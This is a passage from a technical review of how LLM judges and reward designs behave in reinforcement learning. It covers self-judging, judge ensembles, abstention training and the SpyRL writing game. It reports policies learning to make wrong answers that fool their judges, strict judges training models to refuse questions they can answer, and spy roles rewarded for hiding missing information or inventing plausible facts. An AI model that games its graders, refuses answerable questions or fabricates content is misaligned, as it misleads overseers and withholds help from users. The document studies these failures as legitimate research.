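The judge's pass rate combines its treatment of right and wrong answers. Write a for the policy's accuracy, f for the judge's false-positive rate and m for the share of right answers it rejects. Then

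pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, which gives a pass rate of 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716. In one run, f then rose to 0.906, which alone would raise the pass rate to 0.92 with no improvement in the answers.

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because a pass rate can't be higher than 1. Zhou's contribution is to measure how close training comes to this bound. The table gives the bound calculated from accuracy before training. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

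| Policy and task | Accuracy before | Bound on the gap | Gap after | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

The judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. With reasoning allowed, it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. The same judge would do much more damage on harder problems, where more answers are wrong.

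### A judge that answers first

A judge could instead solve the problem itself and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. If the policy's answer is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake. The judge's false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

f ≤ 1 − (share of those problems that the judge solves)

The judge in the main experiment, also Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7%, provided the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge's. But even when told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, which suggests that seeing an answer biased its own calculation.

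Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | 0.906 |
| Recomputes when told to, with the answer in view | 0.719 |
| Writes its own answer first, with the policy's in view | 0.012 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 0.010 |

The two middle figures come from the set of 128 problems, where 0.012 corresponds to about one wrong answer. The other two come from the full test set. On that set, the judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answer also accepted 97% of the right answers, so it wasn't just rejecting more answers overall.

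Zhou then used this judge's verdicts as the training reward. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on the same problems. The reward stopped the policy from learning to mislead the judge, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same. This setup left little room to show an improvement.

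The judge also had an advantage that a self-judge normally lacks. It could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. In ordinary training both could reason, and they would probably make many of the same mistakes. The bound would still hold, but it would allow a high false-positive rate on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Zhou acknowledges that the method needs a judge whose errors are largely independent of the policy's.

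Zhou's programming experiment shows that a judge can overrate programs when it can't solve the problem itself. The experiment involved no training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. The judge's pass rate for its picks exceeded their true pass rate by 0.59 when the same small model judged them, and by 0.38 with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the larger judge's gap to 0.23 but raised the smaller one's to 0.64, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

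A judge that writes an answer first uses it as a reference instead of deciding whether the response looks right. If the judge writes this reference without seeing the response, the reference has label independence. It may still be wrong, and training on it will then teach the judge's mistake. Rewarding agreement with the untrained model's majority answer carries the same risk.

### Why adding judges did not help much

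Using several judges from different companies seems an obvious remedy, since an answer that fools one might not fool the others. Zhou had Llama and Gemma models mark the answers from one run of the main experiment, in which Qwen3-4B had judged its own answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
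| All three accept | 44% | 55% |

Even when all three judges had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed, and the average over three runs was 65%. Training used only Qwen's verdicts, but all three became easier to fool.

If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, their false-positive rates would multiply to 24% before training and 47% after. The actual figures are higher (55% after training), so the judges do tend to accept the same wrong answers. But most of that 55% comes from how lenient each judge was on its own.

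Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, every judge accepts more of them, and so does any voting rule in which an extra "yes" never counts against an answer. Rewarding the policy only when all three judges agreed raised the share of wrong answers that passed the panel from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model that took no part in training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Rentschler and Roberts also saw accuracy collapse when they averaged the verdicts of four models from different families.

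Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. Suppose J judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of their average error is

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

When the judges' errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and four judges cut the variance to a quarter. When the errors are correlated, the variance approaches ρσ² rather than zero as J grows. In one of their tests, four judges reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance no more than 1.8 independent ones would.

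The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge's scores. They prove that random noise in such reference scores looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If three judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and have some quality that all three overrate by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so agreement is no evidence against a shared error. Detecting one requires outside evidence of quality, such as Zhou's hidden check.

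More judges still help a little. Afrin and Shihab had judges pick the best of a very weak model's 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K questions. Averaging five judges' scores found a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge, and the scores of the chosen answers were less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly found more correct answers than a plain average.

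### Judging without a single right answer

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works on GSM8K because correct solutions to a problem all give the same number. If a question had 20 equally good answers and the judge committed to one at random, it would reject 95% of the good responses. A judge that first wrote its own essay on the causes of the First World War couldn't grade other essays by exact match. If it instead accepted essays that reached the same conclusion, it would penalise good essays that argued for a different one.

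The method could still cover the parts of a response that have definite answers, such as an inflation figure, a drug dose or the date of a treaty. If a response about the central bank cites the latest inflation figure, the judge could write down its own figure before reading the response. It would then accept a wrong figure only if it had made the same mistake. This would not check the quality of an essay's argument, which can be poor even when all the facts are right.

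For the rest, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit in advance to a rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves both to future work. Tests suit code, because running them requires no further judgment. A rubric prevents the judge from adjusting its criteria to suit a response it has already read. But the judge must still decide whether the response meets a criterion such as "considers why the bank might wait", and a convincing but empty sentence can mislead it. The bound doesn't cover this verdict, because the judge has no answer of its own to compare with the response.

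Who writes the rubric also matters. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to write its own criteria before it answers and then rewards it partly for meeting them. The paper warns that such a model could earn more by writing a few trivial criteria, and it adds a second reward for meeting a rubric from an outside dataset. On GSM8K, the judge would gain nothing from an easy commitment, since a made-up number would almost never match the policy's answer.

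## What a trained model takes over from its judge

A grader judges only the policy's answers to training prompts, so its judgments matter most if they also change how the policy answers new prompts. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know".

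### Rewards, graders and strictness

The reward is 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open), with a penalty that kept the policy close to the untrained model. The test set had about 750 other questions.

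The graders included the dataset's answer key and five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw only the question and the answer. They also included Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, and a judge that could see the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built graders whose mistakes they chose.

Each of the smaller judges returns the probability that an answer is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer nearly every question. Telling the judge to be strict barely helped. Yue and Vance instead raised each judge's threshold until it accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers, or the share that matched the answer key.

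This strictness makes the grader reject right answers. If a share ρ of all answers is right and the grader accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least a share 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a grader that accepts 35% of the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones, even if every answer it accepts is right.

### Verdicts on single answers

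A lenient judge rewards some wrong answers, and the policy memorises them. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. An artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After a policy was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

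Correct verdicts carried over almost as little. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model, which they sampled 32 times on every new question. If the policy abstained on 38% of the questions, they had the untrained model abstain on the 38% where the fewest samples agreed with its most common answer. A policy that had learned from its grader which answers to trust should have beaten this rule.

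No group of trained policies clearly scored above the rule on a scale where a right answer scores 100 and "I don't know" scores 50. Policies trained with the answer key averaged 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Sonnet averaged 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference averaged 1.0 above, but both of these positive differences could be due to chance.

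Yue and Vance also tracked individual answers, because an average could hide facts gained on some questions and lost on others. Training with the answer key changed 1.5 answers per hundred questions from wrong to right and 1.3 from right to wrong. Some of these changes happen even when the grader has no outside knowledge. Subtracting those leaves 0.4 extra correct answers per hundred questions with the answer key, 0.8 with Sonnet and 1.2 with the judge that had the reference.

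This makes sense for isolated facts, since learning the right answer to one question helps little with the next. The policy mainly learned to abstain when it was unsure. This is still useful because the trained policy does in one attempt what took the untrained model 32 samples.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found much the same about abstaining. The method they studied gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is the same reward on a different scale. The untrained models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions the trained models refused. A good confidence measure applied to the untrained models' answers did as well, at 84.6%. But training also added about five correct answers per hundred answered questions, many more than Yue and Vance found. Yue and Vance penalized drift from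 the untrained model, which may explain part of the gap, because far more answers changed when they removed the penalty.

The form of an answer is an exception, since a policy can apply it to any question. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Training with the OLMo judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, which apparently helped. Of the questions it answered and had previously got wrong, Llama now got about a third right.

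### The capitals of former states

A judge's uncertainty about a whole kind of question carried over to the trained model much more strongly. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states on a test list, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, and of all 65 present-day states. None of these questions appeared in training. After training with the Qwen3.5 judge at its 35% setting, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, but for only 1% of the present-day ones.

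The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers, mainly because of its strict threshold rather than a lack of knowledge. At this setting, the judge accepted only answers it scored above 98%. It gave "Rome", for example, a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic.

Under GRPO, such rejections strongly reinforce abstaining. Suppose seven of eight responses say "Rome" and earn 0, while one says "I don't know" and earns 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned a full point. The update makes "I don't know" more likely after this prompt and, because all prompts share the same weights, after similar ones.

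Yue and Vance tested whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss by replacing the live judge with a fixed copy of the Mistral judge's rejections and changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that the policies then refused to give.

| Rejected of the twelve | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
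| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections differed widely (9% and 54%). Still, every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any run with none rejected. With a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, changing the twelve verdicts raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. Of the capitals that Llama knew, the OLMo judge rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The Llama models trained with this judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

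When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama models trained with the Qwen3.5 judge gave the right answer for 94% of the former-state capitals they had refused to name, so training had not removed this information.

This seems to conflict with *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which found that systematically rejecting right answers only delayed learning. Its checker for arithmetic problems rejected correct answers in a common format or, in an extreme case, in English. The models changed their format, or in one case switched to Chinese, and then learned the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) likewise describes systematic errors as ones a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. But a policy can't change the question, so if the grader rejects "Rome" in any wording, abstaining is the only honest response that still earns some reward.

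### Why the usual checks miss the loss

Questions about the capitals of former states are a small part of any general test. Llama correctly answered 11 such questions among the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions, so refusing them all would lower its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The overall abstention rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because training with strict judges mostly shifted refusals from one kind of question to another. Out of every hundred questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with a grader that rejected right answers at random.

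The loss can also begin at a sensible-looking setting. When the Qwen3.5 judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama scored about as well as with the lenient threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers, but it refused to name 42% of the former-state capitals it had known.

A developer would see the loss by measuring refusals separately for each kind of question, provided they picked the right kinds. Yue and Vance found a second case in questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% for models trained with random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

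They recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind before training. At the 35% setting, this count predicted fairly well which kinds Llama would refuse most, with a rank correlation of 0.65. At the more lenient setting, which a developer is more likely to choose, the correlation was only 0.14.

A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. Policies trained on this vote refused 85% (Qwen2.5) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states. The judges mostly rejected the same answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also reports this familiar weakness of ensembles for rubric-based training.

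The panel's strictness was part of the problem. The panel was more accurate than its members, so it could have used a looser threshold without rewarding more wrong answers than single judges did at their 50% setting. It would then have rejected only two to four of the twelve. Yue and Vance didn't train with the looser threshold, so a panel might still help.

Training against even an answer key can make a policy refuse questions it could answer. On NQ-open, the key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because their wording didn't match, and these errors occurred across all kinds of questions. Four of six Qwen2.5 runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. These models had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they got 4% of new questions right, down from 26% before training.

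### Rewarding the untrained model's majority answer

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, the model may be able to supply its own reward. *TTRL* (2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had already rewarded agreement with a model's majority answer, which they recomputed as the policy changed. Yue and Vance computed the majority answer once, before training. If at least 20 of the model's 32 samples for a question agreed, their answer became the key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

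The table compares this reward with others on PopQA, using the same 100-point scale.

| Trained with | Qwen2.5 score | Llama score | Qwen2.5: former capitals refused | Llama: former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Sonnet | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained model's majority | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
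| Qwen3.5 judge, 0.5 threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, 35% setting | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

Across both models and all three datasets, the majority reward scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key. The key was faulty on NQ-open, which makes this gap look slightly too small. On the other two datasets, the gap averaged 1.2 points. Sonnet and the judge with the reference beat the majority reward by 2.0 and 3.1 points, so knowledge still helped somewhat.

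Most of the gap came from Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, where the model was overconfident. Its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so a cutoff of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. Raising the cutoff to 27 closed the gap. Choosing the cutoff requires some labelled questions, so the method isn't entirely free of labels.

### Why a frozen copy can do well here

Earlier experiments with self-judging went badly because a policy can learn to write wrong answers that even the original judge accepts. In Yue and Vance's method, the frozen copy fixes an answer in advance and a program checks whether the response matches it. The frozen copy never reads the response, so persuasive wording can't raise the reward. It also already contains most of what this task teaches, since the agreement among its samples shows when the model is unsure.

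A judge's mistakes do less damage if they push the model's weights in unrelated directions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why, using experiments on mathematics. Each training step adds up the updates from many prompts. With a hundred times as many prompts, the correct signal becomes a hundred times as large, but the combined effect of such mistakes becomes only about ten times as large.

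Flipping about 20% of the right-or-wrong rewards at random did not change the direction of the expected update. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one to 0.29, where 1 means the two have the same direction. Errors in majority answers behaved like the random flips. A judge that rejects most capitals of former states is probably closer to the length rule, because its errors push many similar prompts the same way.

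Freezing the labels also protects against collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues recomputed the majority-vote labels during training, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. On one large dataset, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then the model drifted towards giving the same answer to every question. Labels from the original model kept training stable.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that rewards based on a model's own confidence eventually collapse regardless of the settings. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under long training in every model it tested except one specialised in mathematics.

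Frozen labels become less useful as the policy changes. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps of training on math, labels from the original model delivered 63% of the correct update, while labels from the current model's majority answers delivered 98%.

### Does a grader need independence or knowledge?

The frozen majority has parameter independence but little error independence, because it rewards the wrong answers that the model is most confident about. More samples can't fix this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that such a bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

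Strict judges from other developers often trained worse policies. For teaching a model when to abstain, it seems to matter less that the judge is knowledgeable or unrelated to the model than that it applies a fixed standard and its errors aren't concentrated on one kind of question. Grading by the model's own majority answer doesn't guarantee this. When Yue and Vance required all 32 samples to agree, Llama refused 59% of the questions about capitals of former states.

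The judge's knowledge matters more when the policy can learn to solve new problems. In Wilson and colleagues' mathematics runs, training on true answers raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on the model's own majority answers raised it only to 77.2%.

### Essays and advice

Yue and Vance's task suits a grader without knowledge because the answers are a few words long, the models are small, and the half point for "I don't know" makes abstaining the main skill to learn. Training lasted only 120 steps, too few to rule out a later collapse. Without the penalty for drifting, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by about half. Both lost categories come from PopQA, and some results are based on two runs.

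Yue and Vance also looked for a similar effect in open-ended responses. Two judges scored untrained models' responses to 1,700 harmless and harmful requests, but the harmless answers the judges rejected weren't concentrated in any category. Yue and Vance therefore couldn't use the data to test the idea, and they trained no models on it.

The same loss could occur in essays or advice only if the judge undervalued some recognisable kind of good response and the policy could produce an alternative that scored higher. If the judge marked down every essay on a topic equally, this would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. But a judge that marked down unusual theses could teach the policy to avoid them even on topics it never trained on. In medical advice, the policy might learn to say "ask your doctor" if the judge preferred that to a correct dose.

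A grader's knowledge might carry over to the policy better for advice than it did for isolated facts, because good advice depends partly on general habits, such as asking what other medicines someone takes before recommending a new one. A policy can apply such a habit to many prompts, much as Llama did with its longer sentences.

The majority reward would be harder to adapt because a program must be able to recognise which responses give the same answer. Thirty-two essays on the causes of the First World War have no majority answer. A developer could take a vote on their theses, but that would reward the model's most common opinion, and no labelled sample could show how much agreement makes a thesis likely to be right.

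## Open-ended tasks recast so that the answer is known

A developer can give an essay task a known answer by changing the task. Suppose five writers work from the same source material, but the developer secretly removes a page from one writer's copy. No program can determine which essay is best, but a program can check a reader's guess about which writer lacked the page, because the developer knows the answer. Training then rewards the model based on this hidden fact instead of scoring its prose directly.

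*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-play, in which models generate their own training tasks or contests, is still used mostly in subjects with checkable answers. Two recent methods try to give writing tasks checkable answers, one through a game and the other through multiple-choice questions.

### A writing game with a spy

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, call the general idea reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). Their version, SpyRL, adapts the party game Who Is the Spy? for five players. The environment picks one player at random as the spy and masks a continuous 20% of the spy's writing prompt. The other four, the civilians, see the whole prompt. Each player writes a story of 300 to 500 words, reads the others' stories, and then votes on who the spy is or abstains if unsure.

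Suppose the prompt is "A lighthouse keeper opens a letter addressed to his drowned predecessor", and the spy's copy lacks the last two words. The civilians write about a letter to a dead man, but the spy has to guess who the letter was for. A story about a letter to the keeper's sister would probably reveal the spy.

A vote earns 1 if it names the spy and 0 otherwise. The reward for a story depends on the votes its writer receives. Write s for the number of votes against the spy, mⱼ for the number against civilian j, and m̄ for the average number against a civilian. The rewards are

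spy: −β(s − m̄)

civilian j: (β/4)(s − m̄) − λ(mⱼ − m̄)

Here β sets how strongly the spy and the civilians compete, and λ sets the penalty for a civilian who attracts more suspicion than the other civilians. The five rewards always add up to zero.

Being the spy is a handicap, so training subtracts each role's running average of past rewards from the new reward. The table shows a round in which player 3 is the spy and gets three votes, while player 1 gets two. β and λ are both set to 1, and the running averages are assumed to be −2 for spies and +0.5 for civilians.

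| Player | Role | Votes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian | 2 | −0.875 | −1.375 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | Civilian | 0 | +1.125 | +0.625 |
| 3 | Spy | 3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Player 1's story becomes less likely, although Player 1 had the full prompt. The spy's penalty is mild because spies usually get caught. For the voters' rewards, the usual GRPO calculation gives each of the three correct votes an advantage of +0.82 and each of the two wrong votes −1.22.

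Training alternates between the two skills. The voters train until they are right about 90% of the time, and then the writers train until the voters are wrong about 40% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained both skills at once on mathematics, the model's accuracy on a test of competition problems fell from 68.2% to 53.1%. Alternating between them raised it to 79.5%.

### Who decides which story is better?

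The environment fixes the spy's identity before anyone writes, so the voting reward has parameter, label and causal independence. But this reward trains only the voters. The rewards for the stories come from the votes, and the paper's algorithm listing calls these rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

The printed instructions give voters the full writing prompt and five signs of a spy: a story that is off-theme, shallow, badly constructed, unoriginal or unlike the others. A voter with these instructions is very close to a judge with a generic rubric. The developers write in the Hugging Face model card for *SpyRL-Qwen3-4B-Writing* that they used "no LLM judge", which is true only in the sense that they didn't bring in an outside one.

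The voters are almost certainly copies of the policy. The paper's notation has separate weights for writers and voters, but the training script loads a single model for both. The experiments also suggest shared weights, because training on voting alone raised the model's mathematics score from 68.2% to 69.2% and would have left a separate writer unchanged. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the game for images, explicitly uses one set of weights for both roles.

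The writing reward therefore lacks parameter independence, and the voters probably share many of the writer's blind spots. The game's advantage over ordinary self-judging is that the voters can't drift freely towards approving everything, because a voter earns a reward only by naming the real spy and earns nothing by abstaining. This tests their ability to spot missing information against a known answer, but it doesn't test how well they judge the quality of a story.

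The formula also gives all four civilians the same reward when every voter finds the spy, however much their stories differ in quality. Civilians' rewards differ within a round only when someone wrongly accuses one of them, and the voting reward trains voters not to do that. At 90% accuracy, civilians receive an average of only half a vote per round. More accurate voting can therefore make the reward less useful for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that, among conventional judges, the most accurate evaluator on a fixed test need not provide the best reward for training.

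The paper is also inconsistent about what the spy sees. The main text and the model card describe a prompt with 20% masked, but according to the printed player instructions, the spy received no prompt. If the prompt were blank, voters would mostly be spotting the story on a different subject, so their votes would be a weaker measure of quality.

### Results in writing and summarization

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters separately on creative writing, summaries of government reports, and mathematics. They compared SpyRL with training on rubric scores from an outside judge and with two self-play methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, in which a model creates its own problems and solves them.

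The table gives the share of story comparisons that the SpyRL model won overall on two sets of writing prompts. The first three opponents are versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Opponent | GPT-4o, WritingPrompts | GPT-4o, WritingBench | People, WritingPrompts | People, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.3% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| R-Zero | 78.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 75.6% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
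| Rubric, Qwen3.5-27B as judge | 59.3% | 56.2% | – | – |
| Rubric, GPT-4o as judge | 48.9% | 48.2% | – | – |

R-Zero and Absolute Zero are weak baselines here because they rely on checkable answers. On WritingPrompts, GPT-4o preferred R-Zero's stories to the untrained model's only 48.8% of the time. The comparisons with rubric-trained models are more informative. SpyRL roughly tied with the model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores and avoided the roughly $900 cost of those scores. GPT-4o also judged this comparison, which probably favoured the model trained on its scores, but SpyRL trained for 100 iterations and the rubric models for only 50.

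Across five summarization datasets, GPT-4o chose the trained model's summaries over the untrained model's in an average of 73.9% of comparisons for the smaller model and 75.4% for the larger. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, rose on all five. On government reports, the smaller model's score went from 30.2 to 36.7, compared with 33.2 for Absolute Zero.

### Choosing the better of two responses

The multiple-choice method computes the reward with a program instead of voters. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes about 20,000 examples from existing preference datasets. Each contains a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected in an earlier judgment. The policy sees both responses in random order, reasons about them and answers A or B. The program gives it 1 if it picked the preferred response and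 0 otherwise.

Both responses exist before training starts, so this reward never scores text that the policy wrote. Persuasive writing can't raise it, and the label stays the same however the policy changes. The reward therefore has parameter, label and causal independence. But the label records an opinion, not a fact. If the people or models who judged the responses tended to favour long ones, the policy can get a higher reward by learning to pick the longer response.

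Yu and colleagues show that features such as length, formatting or tone can easily mislead models. They collected 150 pairs of responses in which these features could distract from quality. Without a rubric, nine models picked the better response only 36% to 54% of the time on average. With a rubric, they picked it 64% to 84% of the time.

A choice between two options is also easy to get right by luck. If the policy guesses, about half of its 16 attempts at a question will be correct, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the correct answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained only on choices compares two recipes for herb tea, argues that the first is better, and then chooses the second.

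Training on choices alone also made the policy's responses collapse in length, as one might expect when a single letter is enough to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues' final method therefore adds a second objective, with a weight of 0.1. The policy writes full responses to a 5% sample of a prompt set, or about 1,000 prompts, and a reward model scores them.

The table compares the method with training on reward-model scores for every prompt in a set of roughly 20,000. Each result in the table is an average over seven benchmarks. "Question prompts" come from the multiple-choice examples, and "general prompts" are a more varied set that includes role-play and creative writing.

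| Model and prompts for full responses | Untrained | Reward model | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, question prompts | 32.66 | 33.85 | 35.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, general prompts | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general prompts | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, general prompts | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The method helped most for the models in the first three rows, which already reason at length before answering. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't, the lead over the reward model was only half a point, and its score on one of the two creative writing benchmarks was slightly lower.

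It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the multiple-choice questions. The first two rows use the same questions and differ only in the 1,000 or so writing prompts, yet the second row's score is 5.2 points higher. That difference is larger than the method's lead over the reward model in any row. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run on those 1,000 prompts alone. A small amount of training with the reward model might do well by itself, since the full amount sometimes did harm. On the question prompts, it lowered the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on IFEval, the test of instruction following, from 72.6 to 67.3.

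They tested whether the preference data alone explained the gains by training with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. That run scored only 33.77, but it didn't include the extra writing prompts either, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing.

### Is a good player a good writer?

Recognizing the better of two essays is a different skill from writing one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same two-way choice, with the same reward, as the dominant way to train a judge. Zhang and colleagues are in effect training a judge and hoping that it will write better. Five of their seven benchmarks depend largely on model judges, and they report no human comparisons. The other two use programs to check whether instructions were followed, which measures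 obedience to constraints more than quality of prose. On each of these two, their best version beat reward-model training by only about 1.3 points.

The evidence for SpyRL is stronger because people also compared the stories. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts and preferred the trained model's about as often as GPT-4o did, so the improvement is unlikely to be only a bias in GPT-4o's judgments. However, each student ranked a separate set of 40 prompts, so the study can't measure how much people agree. The students also didn't compare SpyRL with the rubric-trained models, where the difference was smallest.

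Wang and colleagues also cite the close agreement between GPT-4o and the students. When GPT-4o picked SpyRL overall, the students agreed 91.0% of the time, and GPT-4o picked SpyRL in 93.8% of the cases where the students did. These figures are high partly because SpyRL won most comparisons. If they cover all three opponents, GPT-4o also picked SpyRL in about a third of the cases where the students preferred the other story.

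To show directly that the game rewards quality, the researchers ran 100 rounds of it on writing and 100 on summarization, and had GPT-4o rank the five texts in each round. Texts that received more votes ranked lower on average. But the rankings included the spies' texts, which should be worse because the spies lacked information. Ranking only the civilians' texts would have been a stricter test of whether votes reflect quality among writers with the same prompt.

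The game can also conflict with the task. A civilian who tells the lighthouse story from the dead man's point of view, and never mentions the keeper, might write the best story and still look like the spy. This is more likely because the voters are instructed to treat differences from the other stories as suspicious. The results suggest that this did not make the stories duller than the untrained model's. The smaller model's largest gain on WritingPrompts was in novelty, where it won 84.3% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether its stories became more like one another.

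The spy's role is more worrying in summaries than in fiction, where deception may be harmless. A fifth of the texts come from spies, who get a higher reward for hiding that they haven't seen part of the report. A spy can therefore gain by inventing a plausible finding for the missing passage. Wang and colleagues write that they want the outputs to become "both higher-quality and more deceptive", but neither word overlap nor GPT-4o's preference directly measures whether facts are invented.

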